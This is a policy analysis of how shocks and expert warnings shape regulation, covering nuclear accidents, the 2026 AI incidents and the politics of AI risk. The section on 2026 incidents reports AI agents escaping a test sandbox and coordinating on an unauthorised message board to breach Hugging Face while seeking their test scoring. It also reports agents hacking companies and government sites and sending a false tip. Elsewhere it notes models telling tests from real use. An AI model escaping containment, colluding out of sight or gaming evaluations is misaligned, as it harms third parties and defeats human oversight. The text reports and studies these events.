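*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) compared Gallup's records of public concern with when the US federal government created or reorganised agencies. In most fields, the government made the most of these changes during or soon after the peak in concern, so a short period of alarm can produce agencies that outlast it. But Downs's own example, the environment, fits the cycle only loosely, because American concern about it fell in the 1970s and rose again in the late 1980s.

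In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. He measured the effect of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents by counting news stories and testimony to Congress. All could raise attention, but how Congress responded depended on who was ready to use that attention. Seismologists and engineers came to hearings with plans for preventing damage in the next earthquake. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and the hearings after them were mostly about relief.

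Oil spills show that focusing events can prompt legislation but do not reliably do so. Congress had argued about liability for spills for 14 years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing far more oil, but Congress passed no comparable law on drilling safety.

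### The window that ChatGPT opened

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users within two months. The release affected the problem stream much as a disaster would, because politicians could now try for themselves something they had only read about. Researchers took the opportunity to publish the open letters of 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models.

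Each government's response then depended heavily on the proposals it had already prepared. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, so the European Parliament could add rules on general-purpose models to a bill it was already considering. The act entered into force in August 2024. The US Congress had no such bill, and the Biden administration instead obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and issued an executive order in October. Britain held the Bletchley summit the following month, and both Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test models.

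In the United States, the opportunity to act on AI passed quickly. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, but Congress did little to follow up, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

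This fits Kingdon's theory well, though the comparison with Europe makes the theory look a little stronger than it is, because a ready draft was only one of Europe's advantages. Europe also had fewer leading AI companies to object, and the European Union had been regulating technology companies for years.

### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear accidents allow a closer comparison, since the technology and the international agency were the same each time and the results were not.

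On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. After a critical report from a presidential commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded its own inspection body. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but no treaty followed.

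The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By 26 September, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted two conventions. One requires states to tell others about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, and the other sets out how states ask for and provide help.

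In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but IAEA members adopted only a voluntary action plan. Switzerland then proposed a treaty amendment that would have required safety improvements at existing plants. The United States was among the countries that objected, and in 2015 the treaty's parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

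Comparisons of this kind suggest five conditions that help a shock turn into an international agreement.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes, after two days of Soviet silence | Yes |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes, in much of Europe | Very little |
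| Aligned interests | Not put to the test | Yes, on notification and help | No, on the cost of improving old plants |
| A ready solution | Yes, but a domestic one | Yes, IAEA guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Yes, the Swiss amendment |
| Result | New US rules, no treaty | Two conventions in five months | A voluntary plan and a declaration |

In all three cases the IAEA already existed and the cause was clear, so neither factor can explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties. Both may still be necessary. Without the IAEA, the two sides in the Cold War would first have had to find a forum they both trusted. An unclear cause may also be an obstacle, since disputes over the origin of COVID-19 seem to have hampered cooperation on pandemics.

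Cross-border harm fits the results best. Aligned interests fit them too, but interests are hard to judge independently of the result, because the best evidence that states wanted the same thing is that they signed. The burden of each agreement is a more useful guide. Under the Chernobyl conventions, governments agreed to warn and help one another, while the Swiss amendment could have forced plant owners to spend heavily on old reactors.

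These cases are too few to test the list properly. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table contains three. The cases are also famous, and a list drawn from a set of cases is bound to fit that set. Two accidents from other industries fit it as well. The wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 fouled British and French beaches, and states adopted two conventions on oil pollution through a UN maritime body in 1969. The gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984 killed thousands of people in one country and brought no treaty at the time. But these accidents are famous too, and nobody has compiled the large set of forgotten accidents that a fair test would need.

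### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the AI agents in the test, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports METR's findings that more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were apparently trying mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

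Other disclosures followed. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic, which makes Claude, revealed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, Google reported incidents of its own, and OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into or probed government websites in the United States and Australia. The Australian cases included a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 2 October OpenAI disclosed a hack of another Australian government site. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a week later Anthropic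 said its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent a false tip about a murder in Philadelphia.

These were unusual focusing events. They did little known damage compared with an oil spill, and mattered mostly for what they suggested about more capable systems. "Warning shot", meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable, describes them better. They also do not meet one part of Birkland's definition, because the companies knew about them first. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. METR noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Fallout from Chernobyl set off detectors in Sweden before Moscow disclosed the accident, but an incident inside an AI company may come to light only if the company reports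 it or a victim notices.

### What followed in Washington and the states

Some of the political response was clearly a reaction to the intrusion. On 9 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI and accused it of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. His letter contained 16 detailed questions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The Democrat Chris Van Hollen cited the attack when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. Two House members named the attack as a reason for their Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. House Democratic committee leaders asked five AI companies to report such incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave,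 New AI Rules?*.

The White House preferred to let the industry regulate itself. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September Trump dismissed the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The executives promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Also in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

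But much of what looked like a response had started earlier. In 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a bill to make federal testing of the largest models compulsory, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.) By early May 2026 the administration was considering requiring government clearance before some models could be released, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about cyberattacks, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump's executive order of 2 June was weaker. It lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it, and explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes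 Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. By 1 July the White House was also in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary safety standards. Self-policing was therefore already the plan before the intrusion, and the incidents probably affected the accord's timing and publicity more than its form.

In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) traces the FRONTIER Act to a 269-page draft that its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released on 4 June. They introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility, which makes it easy to mistake for a reaction. The bill would make the largest developers publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. The commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

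The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face made the bill newsworthy, but the bill would probably not have covered it, because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A bill written in response to the attack would very likely have covered it, so the sponsors had probably done most of the drafting beforehand, as Kingdon would have predicted.

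The states had begun legislating even earlier. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September, one for certifying independent evaluators of AI and one for registering AI auditors, but legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025. The alarm may have made it easier for the governor to sign them.

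Other events also make it hard to isolate the effect of the intrusion. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. AP thought lawmakers were responding to Coxon as well as to the attack. The Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas about the incidents in October, but Axios had reported in September that the agency's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

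### The midterms and the bills since

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll is limited evidence of concern about rogue agents because it asked about AI and data centres in one question. A voter who disliked the noise and the electricity bills could give the same answer as one who feared extinction. When pollsters asked about AI separately in October, it ranked far behind the economy.

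The campaign over AI had also begun a year before the vote. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that two state legislators known for AI safety bills, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, had announced runs for the House in the same week. Wiener won his seat. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that a political fund opposed to state AI regulation had raised over $100 million by the end of November 2025.

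By the autumn, Congress had about a dozen proposals for AI safety, ranging from guidelines for AI agents to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a permanent ban on superintelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill, and Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December. Kingdon thought a policy window could close because no solution was ready, but here Congress could not choose between the solutions it had.

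The sharpest disagreement is over whether a federal law should replace stricter state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have replaced many of them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would replace only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. OpenAI called for compulsory national safety rules in September, and Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill in October. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could ask a court to block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. AI safety groups objected, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds and change the language on state laws.

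The Democrats' new majorities are too small to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto on their own. Passing most bills takes 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes, and the Democrats will have at least 259 in the House. But they can investigate without anyone's permission, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many promises to do so.

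A different scandal may produce a law first. In late October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia makes most of the chips on which companies train AI. Members of both parties already had bills to restrict chip exports to China, and by the end of November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill. Hearings about Huang dominated the news in early December. This scandal about spying and trade took up attention that might have gone to the control of AI, at a point when Downs would expect interest to weaken anyway.

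Baumgartner and Jones would look at the venues where critics of self-policing can press their case. These now include state legislatures, the trade commission, a Senate subcommittee on disaster management and a Florida lawsuit that seeks to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The White House has tried to close off some of these venues. An executive order in December 2025 sought to halt state regulation of AI, and in February 2026 the administration told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI safety bill, which then died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

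### Is it sensible to wait for a warning shot?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe hope for a smaller one first. They reason that politicians will find the danger too abstract until something terrible happens, and that many people would then support measures that now seem extreme.

However, governments may never get a smaller catastrophe to learn from. If the first AI system to escape human control is also too capable to stop, they will have no second chance. Governments could learn from nuclear power accidents because no single accident could be so destructive that there would be no later ones to prevent. A shock can also push policy in the wrong direction. A government that has just suffered an AI attack may conclude that it needs stronger AI of its own. And if nobody has prepared a text or an institution in advance, politicians will probably choose whatever is quick and cheap.

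Opponents of waiting also argue that people can recognise a danger before it has killed anyone. Their best example is the atomic bomb, whose power the British and American governments understood before anyone had tested one. The example only partly supports their case, because the two governments responded by building the bomb.

People who think a warning shot will be necessary can reply that they are describing politics as it is. Congress left oil liability unsettled for 14 years before the *Exxon Valdez*, although the risk of tankers sinking was well known. Weber's work on experience and emotion suggests why warnings alone are rarely enough. Campaigners who demand drastic measures too early may also lose credibility they will need later. The more careful people who hold this view want to use the time before a warning shot to draft laws, train inspectors and build relations between governments.

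The two sides largely agree on preparation. They disagree about how likely a serious but survivable accident is to come before an unsurvivable one, which nobody can estimate well, and about whether smaller incidents can also push governments to act. There is some evidence on the second question from 2026, when incidents with no reported deaths led to a Senate investigation of AI within two months, and the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for discussing AI incidents. But small incidents can also make governments less likely to act if people get used to them.

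International agreements like those reached after Chernobyl would be harder to reach for AI. No existing AI body has both technical staff like the IAEA's and all the main rivals as members, and tracing an AI accident may depend on records that only the developer holds. Domestic law is more likely, but it takes time even after a highly visible disaster. The Oil Pollution Act became law almost 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. If a federal AI law took as long after the attack on Hugging Face, it would arrive in December 2027.

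## How scientific warnings are accepted or disputed

Legislators cannot check for themselves whether a climate forecast is sound or whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. They have to rely on experts, who often disagree on the most contested subjects. Political scientists have studied which experts governments listen to and why, mostly in environmental policy, economic policy and arms control.

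### Experts who share an explanation

The best-known account is the theory of epistemic communities. In *Introduction* (1992), Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. The beliefs about causes matter most to governments, because officials want to know how a process works and how each of their options would affect it.

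In Haas's account, specialists gain influence when a government faces a problem it understands too poorly to know where its own interests lie. Officials may not admit this uncertainty until a crisis, a failed policy or a scientific report forces them to. They then ask specialists for advice, and the explanation they receive shapes what they decide they want. Some specialists go on to take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the crisis. If this happens in several countries, their governments may come to want similar things.

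To persuade governments, experts have to agree with one another and appear independent. Haas noted that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argues that experts lose authority if their policy goals come from anything other than their knowledge, since this basis in knowledge distinguishes them from companies and lobbyists. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI, because experts disagree about it in public and many of the best informed work for the companies that build it.

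### How American strategists changed arms control

No two countries have used nuclear weapons against each other, so leaders in the Cold War had to base their expectations on theory. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces much of that theory to a group of American strategists, economists and physicists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT. The group cared less about disarmament, which most earlier campaigners had wanted, than about whether either side could gain by striking first. If both sides could still retaliate after an attack, neither had a good reason to start one.

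This led to the conclusion, which many people found perverse, that defences against missiles were dangerous. A country with good defences might hope to destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest. The rival would fear this and build more missiles.

Several members of the group entered government under President Kennedy, including Jerome Wiesner of MIT, who became his science adviser. American scientists also put the argument to Soviet colleagues at international meetings. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily rejected it. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

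The Soviet Union also had material reasons to sign, since missile defences were expensive and the Americans might have built better ones. The experts won only part of the argument, because the 1972 agreements still allowed both sides to put several warheads on one missile, which many arms controllers thought as destabilising as missile defences. Still, the experts' theory explains more easily than self-interest alone why two rivals would begin by giving up weapons meant to protect their own people.

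### Do governments choose the experts who suit them?

Sceptics argue that leaders accept only advice that helps them do what they already want. The history of missile defence after the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences, supports them. In 1983 President Reagan, encouraged by the physicist Edward Teller, announced a programme to shield the United States from missiles, although many arms-control specialists thought it unworkable and destabilising. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty.

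Haas anticipated the objection and replied that leaders in a crisis may not know which course would serve them politically, so they cannot pick an adviser who favours it. He added that they may keep relying on the experts after the crisis. This is plausible, but it limits the theory mainly to new problems on which nobody powerful has yet taken a position. AI may have been such a problem in early 2023, but it is much less so now that companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it.

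Governments can also find experts to support opposite policies. In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) describes her research on growth hormones for cattle. European and American experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and officials used their interpretations to justify different rules. She also cites work on South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" offered a rival account of AIDS. President Thabo Mbeki's government considered this account and delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

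The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's essay, but few checked whether the experts shared the four kinds of belief. According to Cross, most of the research consists of single case studies. Agreement among experts also does not always help states cooperate. Haas gives the example of international commodity agreements, an effort that collapsed after new research suggested that governments would not gain jointly from cooperating.

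### What makes an assessment acceptable to states

Governments often ask for a formal assessment when the research is too large or too contested for officials to judge. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash, William Clark and colleagues argued that an assessment influences policy when its users find it credible, relevant and legitimate. It is credible if the evidence and reasoning are sound, relevant if it answers questions that decision-makers face, and legitimate if they think its producers treated their interests and values fairly. Improving one of these qualities can damage another. For example, bringing in more governments may make a report more legitimate but give politicians more chances to weaken its science.

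The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, accepts that risk. It has 195 member governments, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Scientists write the long technical chapters of its reports, and government representatives then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists attend the approval sessions and can refuse wording that their chapters do not support.

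Governments use the IPCC's approval process to protect themselves. In 2014 they removed graphs that grouped emissions by countries' income from one summary. But a government that has approved a sentence will find it harder to dismiss later as foreign science, and its officials will know the findings well after arguing over them for a week. The process is slow, with a full cycle taking five to seven years. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

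Approving a scientific report's summary does not oblige governments to act on it, or even to welcome the report. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

### Two assessments of AI

The evidence on AI is harder to assess than the evidence on climate, because companies own much of the latest findings and researchers often publish without waiting for peer review. A report that took six years would be out of date by the time it was published. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write an annual one on the risks of the most advanced systems.

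At the 2023 Bletchley summit, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI. Britain gave him full editorial control. A panel of representatives from about 30 countries, the European Union and the UN could comment and record dissent but not veto anything. Ireland's representative recorded a dissent in the interim version of May 2024, objecting that its tone was too negative.

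The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Governments do not have to approve their text. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientist-led UN body because it might dilute the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy of government involvement.

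| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the experts | The panel's elected bureau, largely from government nominations | Its chair, whom Britain appointed, recruits the writers; governments nominate the advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who controls the text | Scientists write the chapters; governments approve the summary | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
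| What it may cover | Climate science, effects and responses, without prescribing policy | General-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them, without recommending particular policies | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, without prescribing policy |
| How often | A full cycle takes five to seven years | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with the first summary due in July 2026 |

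Bengio's team published its first full report in January 2025, two shorter updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026. The second edition described rapid but uneven progress in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. Several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes the tests less informative. The report found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

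The United States did not back the second edition of Bengio's report, and in February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN panel's members, while 117 voted in favour. This may have had little to do with the science of AI, since the Trump administration had announced a month earlier that it was also leaving the IPCC. But an assessment is less likely to influence AI policy if the government of the country with most of the leading AI companies will not endorse it.

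### How much AI experts agree

Experts agree more about what to study than about what will happen. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and government safety institutes. The priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and clear red lines for abilities that undermine human control. The consensus is explicitly not a policy document. Two people can agree to run a test while expecting opposite results, so agreement on research priorities is only part of what Haas meant by an epistemic community.

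Open letters were meant to show wider agreement. Bengio signed the extinction statement of May 2023, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date or remedy, which made it easier to sign. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, but the three company heads did not. Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

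A letter shows who is willing to be associated with a view, but not how many of their colleagues share it. Surveys are better at measuring that, though they have their own problems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those invited. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Another version of the question asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

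Those answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe from AI that involves a failure of control cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from AI of any kind. Different researchers answered each version, but the groups were large, so the wording probably affected the answers. The medians should not be treated as measurements of the risk. A more reliable finding is that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more.

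Sceptics prefer a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Brookings cites the survey's finding that 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. However, the question was about one method of building AI and did not mention danger. A researcher could doubt that method and still expect a better one within a few years.

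More discussion may not bring people who are worried about AI and sceptics into agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues had 11 people from each group debate for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The groups were closer on the chance of a broader range of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, with medians of 40 and 30 per cent respectively. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly the world could change.

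### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies first have to turn new methods into useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use the decades of AI adoption to develop ordinary controls, such as audits, fail-safes and limits on what a system may access. They also doubt that greater intelligence alone would give a machine power over the world.

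Much of the dispute over AI warnings depends on whether AI must spread widely before it can do great harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in OpenAI's testing programme, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was an ordinary failure to isolate dangerous software. Bengio and colleagues, who worry much more about loss of control, also think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. But they report that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their safety work and oversight. If humans cannot check that work, adding ordinary controls may not be enough.

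Brookings, which considered existential risk from AI remote in 2025, quoted a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng that compares worrying about this risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison assumes that people would notice the risk growing, as they would notice colonists arriving on Mars.

### Who benefits from talk of extinction?

Some critics distrust the warnings because of who gives them. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues with whom they had written a well-known critique of language models answered the open letter calling for a pause. They argued that it exaggerated the power of AI and drew attention away from companies that were already exploiting workers and reproducing discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such distraction among people who read headlines about extinction, but did not test the effect on research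 funding or legislation.

Ng made a different accusation in October 2023, saying that large companies were promoting fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate for a licensing system that May. But the companies' other conduct fits the accusation poorly. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor vetoed. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

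AI companies have often fought strict rules, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted those rules to keep out competitors. The accusation that they want a mild national law to replace stricter state laws is easier to defend. Neither accusation explains the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers.

### How the tobacco and oil industries organised doubt

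Disagreement among scientists can be honest, but companies have also paid to create or prolong it. In January 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, American tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to support research into smoking and health. The committee they set up funded a lot of real research, much of it on other possible causes of disease, which allowed its spokesmen to say that the question of whether smoking caused cancer remained open. Journalists who wanted balance quoted them alongside cancer researchers. A tobacco executive explained the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major companies had deceived the public for decades.

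Parts of the fossil-fuel industry followed a similar course. The Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, publicly questioned the science of climate change in the 1990s, although it told its members in a 1995 internal paper that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed that a few scientists had defended both industries. One was the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had run a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

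The strategy worked because governments were reluctant to act while the science seemed unsettled, so the companies only had to prolong the argument, not win it. The best evidence that they were organising doubt, and not merely expressing it, is that what they wrote privately differed from what they said in public. No comparable set of documents from an AI company is publicly known. The risks of advanced AI are also much more uncertain than those of smoking were by the 1960s, so people can doubt that AI threatens extinction without being secretly paid to do so.

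### What AI companies spend on politics

Spending to influence laws and elections is well documented. OpenAI raised its spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. Both counts include hospitals, banks and others that merely use AI, and disclosure forms rarely show what a lobbyist asked for.

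Leading the Future, the $100 million political fund against state regulation, drew much of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Meta set up its own political committees. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

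Companies and foundations also fund the experts. Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its general donors and says that donations did not influence its commentary, which quotes Meta's then chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, with approval. On the other side, Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe, funded much of the research on preventing one. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that the foundation had also helped to pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Haas saw experts taking government posts as part of how knowledge normally reaches the state, but the fellows' critics thought the arrangement looked like lobbying. A donation does not make an argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check whether experts with other donors support the same argument.

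### When the seller gives the warning

Warnings from AI companies are informative because their staff can study systems that outsiders cannot, and because most companies prefer not to call their own products dangerous. But there is also reason to suspect these warnings, since danger can be good publicity in this industry. A model that might threaten humanity sounds capable enough to be useful to customers. A company can also use the warning to justify building the system, by arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise build it first.

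How much a warning should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the company would have been to give it if there were no danger. In Bayes' rule,

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × *P*(warning | danger) / *P*(warning | no danger).

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. If the company has a 90 per cent chance of issuing a vague warning when the danger is real and a 60 per cent chance when it is not, the warning should multiply the official's odds by 1.5, raising the estimate only to about 14 per cent. If the company has a 50 per cent chance of making a specific and embarrassing admission when the danger is real and a 5 per cent chance when it is not, the admission should multiply the odds by 10, raising the estimate to about 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why an official should pay more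 attention to admissions that harm the company's interests.

By this standard, Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked three companies counts for more than a speech about superintelligence, because it exposed the company to subpoenas. Some employees have also been willing to lose money in order to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. He was sincere, but his forecasts could still be wrong. Haas thought scientists could remain independent while working for a company, and cited industry researchers who had stood by their findings on the atmosphere even though these went against their employer's immediate interests.

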